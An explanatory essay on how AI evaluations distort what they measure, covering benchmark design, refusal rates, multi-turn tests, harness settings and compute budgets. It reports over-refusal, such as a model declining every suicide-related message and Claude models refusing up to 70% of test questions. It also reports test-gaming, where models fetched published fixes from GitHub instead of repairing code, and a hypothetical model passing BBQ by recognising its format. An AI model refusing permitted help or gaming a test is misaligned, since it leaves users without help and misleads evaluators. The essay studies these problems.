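# Distortion in AI evaluations and when it is acceptable for a stated purpose

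## What an AI evaluation is and what it means for one to distort

An AI evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system tasks under set conditions and turns what the system does into a score or a verdict. Developers run evaluations to compare models and track their progress, and companies run them before deploying a system. Regulators have begun to use them too, and under the European Union's AI Act they help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The most familiar kind is the benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that researchers take to represent some task or capability and share as a framework for comparing models. Once people have chosen the tasks, data and metrics, a quantitative benchmark runs without their direct intervention. Other evaluations involve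 people throughout, such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a system in live exchanges.

People who commission an evaluation want to know what the system does, or would do, in situations outside the test (the target behaviour), and rarely care about the test tasks themselves. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) therefore treats evaluation as a problem of inference, in which the observed responses are evidence about properties of the system that nobody can observe directly, and computing a metric is only part of the work.

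### The steps from a question to a claim

In an invented case, a retailer wants a language model to run its customer-service chat and needs to know whether the model can work without staff checking each reply. The evaluation takes six steps.

1. Construct. The retailer decides what it wants to measure and settles on "giving customers correct help". An ability or tendency of this kind, which nobody can observe directly, is a construct.
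2. Tasks. Staff write 200 questions with a reference answer for each, such as how long a customer has to return a pair of shoes.
3. Test conditions. Each question arrives as a single message in a fresh chat. The assistant can search the shop's policies but cannot open customer accounts. The software that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and limits is the harness.
4. Grader. A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong.
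5. Summary score. The assistant gets 180 of the 200 questions right, or 90%.
6. Claim. The retailer concludes that the assistant answers nine in ten customer questions correctly and can work unsupervised.

Each step replaces something large with something smaller. For example, 200 questions represent everything customers might ask, and one number summarizes the 200 replies. Each replacement can leave out or alter something that matters. The system or its developer may also adapt to the test, which changes what the same six steps measure.

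### Distortion and random error

Suppose the retailer goes ahead, and staff later check a very large sample of the assistant's replies to real customers. Real chats run to eight or ten messages. Customers correct themselves, ask about two orders at once and refer back to earlier messages. In these chats the assistant answers 78% of questions correctly.

Some of the gap between 90% and 78% could be luck. The assistant might have scored 88% or 93% on a different 200 questions of the same kind, and because language models often vary their answers, it could get a different score on the same questions in a second run. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 90% gives a range of roughly 86% to 94%, which is well above the 78% from real chats.

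What remains after luck is distortion: a systematic difference between what an evaluation reports and the target behaviour, caused by how its makers built it. In symbols,

reported score = target behaviour + distortion + random error.

Random error averages out to zero over many repetitions of the test, but distortion does not. If the long-run average of the retailer's test is 90%, the distortion is 12 points. Writing 20,000 questions of the same kind would narrow the range to less than half a point on either side, but the distortion would still be 12 points.

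Consistent results can therefore still be distorted. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a model judge with a position bias, which means it favours an answer because of its place in the comparison. The judge can make this error so consistently that its scores count as reliable, and a reliability analysis will not expose it. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a set of lectures for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) likewise warn that errors in AI measurements are unlikely to be "classical", the random scatter that standard statistical methods assume. Training data, network design and the sorting of answers into categories can all push the results in a particular direction.

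The size of a distortion also depends on which behaviour someone wants to estimate. Suppose the assistant remained 90% accurate on every question, even in long chats. If a chat contained eight questions and the errors were independent, only 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of chats would be free of mistakes. The 90% would then be an accurate estimate of the share of answers that are correct, but about 47 points too high as an estimate of the share of customers who are told nothing false.

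### Omission, idealization and mistake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes two kinds of simplification. In abstraction, a scientist leaves features out. A model of the planets may give their positions over time and disregard their other properties, and on one common view it contains nothing false. In Galilean idealization, the scientist deliberately assumes something false, such as that the ice of a rink is frictionless when it has a little friction.

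The retailer's test contains both abstraction and idealization. It abstracts by recording whether a reply was correct but not whether it was polite. It idealizes by presenting every customer as someone who states the whole problem in one clear message, which the staff know is untrue. If a dozen of the reference answers still give last year's return period and nobody has noticed, the grader will mark correct replies wrong. This is a mistake, and the staff cannot allow for it because they do not know about it, whereas they can write down a simplification they chose and measure its effect.

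The line between omission and falsehood is less clear than the examples suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that an abstraction never contains anything false, while others also count it as abstraction when the modeller neglects a factor that has a causal effect. In an evaluation, whether an omission makes a claim false depends largely on how the claim is worded. "The assistant answered 90% of single questions correctly" is true but narrow. Without the word "single", the same omission would make the claim false as a statement about customers.

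### Messick's two threats

In educational testing, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two major threats to how well a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. One is construct under-representation, in which a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, helping a customer includes remembering what the customer wrote five messages ago, but none of the retailer's 200 questions requires this.

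Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers score low on a subject they know. Scores can also be too high, as when some of the people taking a reading test already know the passage well. Contamination is the equivalent for a language model. If the staff copied their questions from the shop's public help page, the model's training data may have included the questions and answers, in which case its score will partly reflect recall.

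Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment, and that what counts as irrelevant depends on how people interpret the score. For example, reading demands belong in a subject test if its only purpose is to predict performance in a job that needs both reading and subject knowledge. Similarly, if a grader fails any reply in the wrong format, those failures are irrelevant to a claim about the assistant's knowledge of shop policy, but the retailer needs to know about them if the shop's chat window cannot display such replies.

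For this reason Messick treated validity as a property of the meaning that people give to scores, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly places the limits of benchmarking in machine learning in the strength and justification of the inferences that people draw. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks and concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. In that review, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or gave no definition, and slightly under half reported no argument or evidence that they measured it. These figures do not fully support the paper's conclusion. They show that many benchmark makers have not justified their benchmarks, but a benchmark without a stated justification may still be good enough for some modest use, such as noticing that a new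 version of a model is worse than the old one.

### Why an evaluation without distortion is not worth having

Making a test more like real use reduces distortion, but there is a limit to how realistic a test can be. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that testing a system on every possible input and in every condition of use is infeasible. If the retailer let the assistant serve real customers for a year and had staff check every reply, the results would contain almost no distortion. But they would arrive a year late, the checking would use up much of the labour the assistant was meant to save, and real customers would bear the harm of any wrongly refused refunds. The harm can be more serious with other systems. A fully realistic test of whether a system could help intruders break into a hospital's network would involve a real break-in, which is what the testers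 want to prevent.

Dell and Rambachan illustrate this with a Borges story in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire it depicts. The map is perfect but useless because it doesn't reduce anything. They call measurement a "disciplined simplification of reality" and ask whether a simplification keeps the features needed to answer the question at hand.

Making an evaluation partly realistic is often worthwhile, but adding realism does not always reduce distortion. Messick thought construct-irrelevant variance was a particular problem in lifelike simulations, because people rely on clues in a rich setting, and some of those clues have nothing to do with the skill being tested. Realism can also conflict with a model's other virtues. The biologist Richard Levins argued in a 1966 essay, summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no single model can maximise every virtue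 at once, so a scientist may have to give up some realism to gain generality.

So far, distortion has been a drawback to accept for the sake of other benefits. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, the philosopher Elgin (2022) goes further and argues that some inaccuracies are themselves useful. One example is the ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and ignores the forces between its molecules. Physicists have a more accurate alternative, the virial equation, to which they can keep adding terms for those forces indefinitely. They still use the simple law because, at low pressure, the extra terms add nothing useful and obscure the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Another example is a dripping tap, where drops of quite different liquids have the same shape at the moment they break off. Physicists can explain this by treating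 the water as a vertical line and neglecting gravity, whereas a complete description of each drop would obscure what the drops have in common.

An evaluation can work the same way. Evaluators might read ten thousand logs of real chats without noticing that the assistant fails when a customer changes a delivery address after payment, because each log differs from the next in fifty other ways. With artificial questions that are identical except for the change of address, they would find the failure within an hour.

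The philosopher Michael Strevens holds instead that the accurate parts of a model provide the explanation, and that its idealizations are harmless because they misstate only things that make no difference to what is being explained. Both positions lead someone reading a test score to much the same check, which is whether the feature the test falsifies makes a difference to the question. Elgin also insists that an inaccuracy that illuminates for one purpose may mislead for another. An economist can treat car buyers as rational agents when explaining overall sales, but a psychologist can't do so when explaining why teenage boys like flashy cars.

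Her argument is also limited to evaluations meant to improve understanding, and many evaluations exist to supply a number that somebody will act on. The single-question format may be an excellent way to find out which policies the assistant has wrong, but it is a poor way to estimate how many customers will get a wrong answer next month, because the length of a chat affects that number.

### Whether "all models are wrong" excuses anything

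The statistician George Box wrote in 1979 that "all models are wrong but some are useful". In his next sentences, which the web page *All models are wrong* reproduces, he claims only that well-chosen simple models often give useful approximations, so the first half of the quotation doesn't justify a bad test.

*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes at length the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer's description of how the abuse works. Someone builds a model to explore what follows from certain assumptions, and others begin to cite the result as though it described the real economy. When a critic questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic ones and that the conclusion should stand until the data refute it. Pfleiderer calls such models chameleons because they pass as claims about the world without getting the scrutiny such claims normally get. The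 retailer's 90% could be misused in the same way. It is a result about single questions, but a sales brochure could present it as the share of customer queries the assistant resolves, and defenders could answer every objection by saying that all benchmarks simplify.

Pfleiderer would filter models for realism before anyone takes them seriously as a guide to policy. Hatcher and Minford (2023) object that economists should not reject a model in advance for its assumptions but should test it rigorously against data wherever possible. This advice suits the retailer, who will soon have plenty of real chats to compare with the test. It helps much less when someone uses an evaluation to rule out a danger before release, because the data that could refute the result would be the harm itself. In that case, critics of the assumptions should get an answer before the system is released.

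Luo and Chua (2026), however, argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that physicists can test an idealized model by comparing it with a somewhat less idealized one, and so learn the range within which it holds. They grant that physicists never have a complete description of anything, and that some idealizations, such as Einstein's static universe, have failed badly. Niels Bohr's model of the atom ignored relativistic effects on the electron. Arnold Sommerfeld included them and recovered Bohr's results for electrons that move slowly compared with light. The comparison was informative even though Sommerfeld's model still treated the proton as having no inner structure.

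Luo and Chua argue from physics, but the retailer could use the same procedure. Staff could act out a hundred chats of eight messages each. These chats would still be artificial, since employees playing customers are more patient than real customers. But if the score fell from 90% to around 80%, that would be enough to show that the original figure holds only for single questions.

Even then the retailer would not know whether to discard the test. If it requires 85% accuracy before it lets the assistant work alone, the 12-point distortion turns a fail into a pass. If it only wants to choose between this assistant and a rival that scored 84%, the distortion does no harm if long chats also lower the rival's score by 12 points. If they lower it by only 4, the rival is more accurate in real use, at 80% against 78%, and a retailer relying on the test would choose the wrong assistant. A small distortion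 that affects the candidates unequally can thus change a ranking that a large but equal one would leave intact. Whether a distortion is acceptable depends on how the result will be used, and this dependence on use is the starting point for both the philosopher Wendy Parker's account of adequacy for purpose and the testing scholar Michael Kane's validity argument. Anyone using an evaluation therefore has to ask which purposes its distortion is acceptable for and how to check that.

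## Choosing what to measure and which tasks stand for it

The retailer took its first two steps quickly, deciding to measure "giving customers correct help" and having its staff write 200 questions. Nobody settled beforehand whether a reply is correct help if it gives the right return period but omits the exception for sale items, or if it answers the question a customer typed when they obviously needed something else. The staff decided such points one by one as they wrote the reference answers, probably without noticing, and each decision changed what the test measures.

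### Four levels between an idea and a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences that makes these decisions explicit. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to an idea. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs that count towards it. The measurement instrument is whatever turns those signs into numbers, such as guidelines for human annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

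Wallach and colleagues' main example is a measure of how much a language model's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every view of what demeans people. To turn this into a definition, they pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They then add up how often each pattern appears. This leaves out all other groups and common slurs, which are not on the list. It also leaves out the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which they imagine a member of that group pointing out. Adding up the counts also gives a comparison with vermin the same weight as a remark that somebody is getting rusty.

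The next loss comes from the measuring instrument, which here is the people who look for the patterns. Sociolinguists know what to look for, members of the three groups know how such remarks feel, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. A crowdworker who reads that a colleague is "past her sell-by date" may take it for a harmless joke and miss that it compares a person to an object, which makes the count too low. The sample of the model's output also matters. If the researchers collect a thousand replies to requests for recipes, they will find almost none of the patterns, whatever the model writes about retirement homes. Anyone who reads the final number as "how demeaning the model is" relies on all of these choices.

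Keeping the levels apart makes it easier to find which choice was wrong. People who can't read code can still object to a written definition. Researchers can also compare the results with a measure of merely hostile text. If the two sets of results are nearly identical, the test has probably measured hostility rather than what it was meant to measure.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, offer only a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one, and could easily disagree. MATH is meant to measure "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath the potential to contribute to research, yet people describe both benchmarks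 as tests of mathematical reasoning. Even a concept as concrete as copying from training data needs a definition, since someone has to decide whether the threshold is 30 copied tokens (the word fragments that models process) or 50.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends designing safety tests in a similar way, by narrowing a broad concern to an outcome and then to something measurable. The concern might be that a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon, and one outcome to test is that the model can supply technically sound protocols. Testing this is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a non-expert could follow the protocols in a laboratory.

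Some developers object that existing evaluations work well enough and that adopting the framework would take time. Wallach and colleagues concede that it would be a lot of work, but reply that tests which "kind of work" are no longer sufficient as more people depend on the systems. They also want a higher standard of evidence where more is at stake, which seems the right way to limit the work. The retailer could write down what it means by correct help in an afternoon, without consulting sociolinguists.

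### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often benchmark makers take these steps with care. *The Benchmark Trap* relies on this review of 445 benchmarks. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its makers wanted to measure, how they chose the tasks, how they scored the answers and what evidence they gave that the test measured the right thing.

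About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly 59% of all 445 benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. A missing definition is the more serious problem. "Harmlessness" will remain contested however carefully somebody defines it, but a written definition at least gives readers something to disagree with.

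Benchmark makers often chose tasks because they were easy to obtain. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from readily accessible datasets, a practice known as convenience sampling, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

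Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Omitting them causes no distortion, but readers then can't tell a real difference from luck. If one assistant scored 90% on 200 questions and another scored 87% on a separate set of 200, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point difference between their scores.

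The review's figures are less exact than they look. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The label "contested" probably depended a good deal on who applied it, though a missing statistical test is easier to establish. The review is good evidence that weak definitions and convenient tasks are common in published benchmarks, but it did not cover developers' internal tests.

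OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains how the company chooses tasks for some of those internal tests. When its staff find a way a model misbehaves, they often build a fixed set of tasks around it and run the set on later models. Such a set is good for detecting when an old fault returns, but it can't show how often a model misbehaves overall, because every task in it comes from a known fault. OpenAI therefore also observes models in real use and has AI agents search for new faults.

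### BBQ and the trick question

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) uses a reasonable definition of bias, but its tasks have problems. According to Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page, a model gets each multiple-choice question in two versions, one without the information needed to answer it and one with it. An invented example might read: "A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old rang the bank's help line. Who had forgotten the password?" The options are the younger caller, the older caller and "cannot be determined", which is the correct answer in the first version. The second version adds a sentence saying that the younger caller had forgotten it. A model that relies on a stereotype about old people will pick the older caller in the first version, and perhaps even in the second.

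However, a model could also get every question right by recognizing the format. A short passage about two people from different groups, followed by an option that declines to choose, looks like a trick question. A model that has seen many such questions could learn to pick "cannot be determined" unless the passage gives the answer. That model might still portray older workers as unable to use the printer in every office story it writes.

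A second model has no preference between young and old, but it assumes that every question has a person as its answer. When the passage doesn't identify one, it picks at random. It gets all the settled questions right and all the open ones wrong, for a score of 50%. Anyone who chose between the two models on accuracy would choose the biased one.

Counting the direction of the errors would correctly find no bias in the unbiased model, because its wrong answers would fall equally on young and old. But it would miss the other model's bias, because that model makes no errors. Testers need a different kind of task to detect that bias. They could ask for a hundred job references for people with identical careers, changing only the ages, and compare the results.

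These two models are invented extremes, and we cannot tell from a BBQ score how closely a real model resembles either. In 2023 Anthropic named BBQ as one of two popular multiple-choice tests that had given it difficulty. A year later, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) included BBQ among the five benchmarks in a suite meant to standardize safety testing, so its results reach people who have never seen the questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced scores from that suite for models from six companies, and all the BBQ scores were between 0.93 and 0.99. Stanford AIMS marks the test as saturated, meaning scores are now too close to the top to separate models well.

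With about a thousand questions, the standard error of a score of 0.97 is only half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.93 and 0.99. But the lower-scoring model may be more prejudiced or just worse at reading comprehension, and accuracy alone can't show which.

BBQ remains useful for comparing versions of the same model. If accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.85 after an update, the developer would have good reason to read the failed questions. But a high score does not support the claim that a model will treat applicants fairly when it ranks their CVs.

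### Refusal rates and the user in crisis

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer. It is an appealing measure of safety because a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and refusals are fairly easy to recognize.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a research post from November 2026, instead defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Under this definition, refusing is only one way to reduce harm, and in some conversations it may increase harm.

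Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the post's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would never offer support or direct anyone to human help. Anthropic considers "simply declining to engage" with a user in crisis a failure in its own right.

The two measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a test contains 100 requests for methods of self-harm and 100 messages from people who describe their own distress. Model A declines all 200. Model B declines 98 of the requests for methods and answers every distressed user with sympathy and a crisis line number. The refusal rate is 100% for Model A and 49% for Model B. If graders instead judge whether each reply was appropriate, Model B gets 198 of 200 right, or 99%, and Model A gets at most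 50%.

Statistical evidence also suggests that strictness is only part of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between models, which the researchers interpreted as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. If refusal captured everything these benchmarks measure, one factor should have been enough. But a different set of benchmarks might produce different factors.

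Refusals can also improve a model's record on truthfulness, because a model that declines to answer can't state anything false. In OpenAI's 2025 tests for false statements, Anthropic's Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI noted that so many refusals limit the models' usefulness.

The usual remedy is to count both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to measure both and to separate severe cases from milder ones. In December 2026 a benchmarking company released an index based on a similar idea. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as a balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Such an index would penalize a model that refuses everything. But a message from someone in crisis doesn't fit easily into either category, because the reply should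 be judged mainly by what it does for that person.

Judging whether a response is appropriate is harder than spotting a refusal. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic advises involving subject experts, such as psychologists and biologists, who can determine what is appropriate. It also describes a case from Anthropic in which an AI judge passes a reply because it contains a warning, even though the reply also contains harmful information. A better definition of safety therefore makes grading harder and more prone to error.

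According to Ryan, Anthropic wants developers to prioritise defining what they want to measure before they test, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. It also asks them to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Business Standard adds a distinction between tests that observe how a model behaves and tests that show whether a particular change caused the behaviour. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people measure safety, since it sells models that these tests would grade, but the objection to refusal rates rests on what the rate counts rather than on trust in the company.

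A refusal rate can still test a safeguard against requests that a model should always decline, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. It is a poor basis for choosing a model for a counselling service. It is also a doubtful measure for much of biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic thinks a flat refusal is rarely appropriate and wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details.

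### One message and one language

The retailer's test stopped after the customer's first message, and many safety tests do the same. People who want harmful information from a model often work up to it gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may still fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and the plan becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

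Anthropic's results for two of its own models show that single-message tests can miss a large difference between models. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6%. In longer conversations, the figures were 56% and 86%. The conversations may have been harder in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

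Different forms of multi-turn test support different claims. Mai, Gausen and colleagues, in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, worked with law enforcement and policy experts on conversations about romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. In the simulations that Business Standard describes, a second model plays the user and reacts to each reply, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. A longer conversation therefore gives the model more chances to fail, so scores from five-message and twenty-message conversations aren't comparable.

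In another test, Anthropic has a model continue real conversations in which an older model had sometimes responded badly. The company says this measures whether the newer model can recover from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning.

Multi-turn tests also tend to have fewer items. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-turn tests but only 100 for complex multi-turn ones. At a score of 86%, 100 conversations give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, whereas 1,000 single messages at 98% give less than half a point. Testers who switch to conversations accept more random error in return for less distortion, which is clearly worth it when scores in the two formats differ as much as they did for Opus 4.1. They also have to allow for simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones.

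A single-turn test is adequate for a product that takes one message and returns one answer, such as a tool that labels comments as abusive. The same test does not show how a companion chatbot behaves over an evening of conversation.

A test written only in English leaves out a different part of the construct. It may measure refusals and helpful replies well, but only for people who write in English. Translating the questions fills some of the gap, but according to Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, slang, coded terms, crisis services and cultural norms also vary by region, and they affect both what users write and what a good reply contains. Even an accurate Portuguese translation of an American test might reward a model for recommending 988, the American crisis line, to someone in Lisbon, where that advice is useless.

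English-only tests are still good enough for some decisions. A developer can use one to check whether an update has made a model worse for English-speaking users, or as part of the evidence for launching a service in the country whose slang and crisis lines the test reflects. To offer the same model in Portuguese, the developer needs tests written by people who know how Portuguese speakers ask for help and where they can get it.

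## Setting the test conditions: prompts, tools, budgets and safeguards

The retailer's staff gave the assistant a search tool and one try at each question. With the same model and questions, it would almost certainly have scored above 90% if they had allowed three tries and counted the best reply, and it would probably have scored far lower without the search tool.

The right settings depend on what the evaluators want to know. To find out how an assistant will serve customers, they should copy the settings of the finished product, including its instructions and time limits. To compare two models on equal terms, they should give both the same settings, even if neither will be deployed that way. To find out what a determined criminal could do with a model, they should use the settings under which it performs best.

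### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

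The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a long game into a summary, which is called compaction.

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is from the maximum level and the 99.9% from a level two steps lower. The full results allow a comparison at equal effort:

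| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness changes the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, so someone who saw only the Standard column would wrongly conclude that Astra needs high effort to play well. At maximum effort, the Adapter run also cost less than the Standard run, at about $17,000 against $26,000.

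ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because models from every company get the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it, and it now publishes both results with labels.

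OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The lower figure misdescribes OpenAI's products, because the company trains its models to work with retained reasoning and sells them that way, though it also has a commercial interest in the higher figure.

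The same test conditions can distort different models' scores by different amounts. A model that learned to rely on retained reasoning probably loses more performance under the Standard harness than one that learned to keep good notes. The Standard scores are therefore sound evidence about how models compare under a minimal interface, but a company choosing between finished products should test each one in the harness it comes with.

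Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, The Next Web included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### How much the harness usually matters

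Researchers disagree about how typical such gaps are. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a smaller version of *SWE-bench Verified*, a test in which models repair faults in real software. Moving from a coding harness to a general-purpose one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, so its position relative to the other two depends on the harness.

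Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects when they ran seven models in three coding harnesses that people use in practice. They also reran unchanged set-ups to see how much scores vary when nothing is changed. At the median, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, and so did running the same harness again. With some models, the harness made a larger difference. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of the others.

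These findings are compatible if the main problem is a harness that fits the task or the model badly. Liu and Han tested finished coding products, whereas the largest losses came from putting models into a general-purpose harness. Liu and Han also cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A programmer choosing between finished coding tools can therefore ignore a difference of two or three points in published scores, but an evaluator who builds a makeshift harness could halve a model's score without noticing.

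Access to tools can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models could use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access because they wanted to measure repair skill, not searching.

Prompts also affect scores, though the evidence is thinner. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment on τ-bench, in which models serve simulated customers. Changing only the agent's strategy, such as whether its prompt contains worked examples, moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 percentage points. This was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, and random variation between runs accounted for about 2 of those tasks.

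### What $300 buys, and what $220,000 buys

A second attempt can raise a model's score even when the model has not changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems, one through the web app and one in Epoch's harness. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not exactly the same six. If a success in either run counts, the score rises to eight problems (17%).

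Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a newer benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. The protocol allows one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

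Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. The benchmark run alone cost roughly $20,000.

The figure of 2 is the right one for comparing the five models, because all of them worked under the same protocol. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a solution costs about $10,000 on average at this success rate. The figure of 5 shows that Astra can solve at least those five problems, but it is not a success rate, because Epoch tried some problems more often than others. Comparing it with another model's zero would be unfair when that model never had the extra attempts.

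The extra attempts make the official score of 2 easier to interpret. Astra solved the two problems counted in that score in all ten of its attempts at them, each time for less than $300, so luck probably had little effect on the score. It solved a third problem in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. Of the 63 problems it never solved, it attempted 56 between two and five times.

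Even the $300 limit was hard to enforce. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at Sol's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to at least $545. Epoch recalculated the costs and disallowed a third solution, which had cost $405. It could not correct the budget display shown to the model during the run, which read about $160 when the model had really spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a correct display might have changed how the model paced its work, but they judged keeping the run better than discarding it. That is reasonable given that the other models scored zero, but if one of them had solved three problems, the ranking could have depended on the error.

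### Why a capability score is a lower bound

Astra solved five of the problems, but its failures on the rest don't prove that it can't solve them. It may have found a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch gives the example of another Erdős problem, for which an 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines to formalize.

The same asymmetry applies to capability tests in general. Let *S*(*h*) be a model's score under settings *h*. The best it can do is the highest score over all possible settings, so for any particular *h*,

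*S*(*h*) ≤ best possible score.

Apart from random error and grading mistakes, a measured score is a lower bound on capability. Elicitation is the attempt to raise that bound by finding the settings under which the model performs best. If evaluators put little effort into elicitation, the bound may be too low to be useful.

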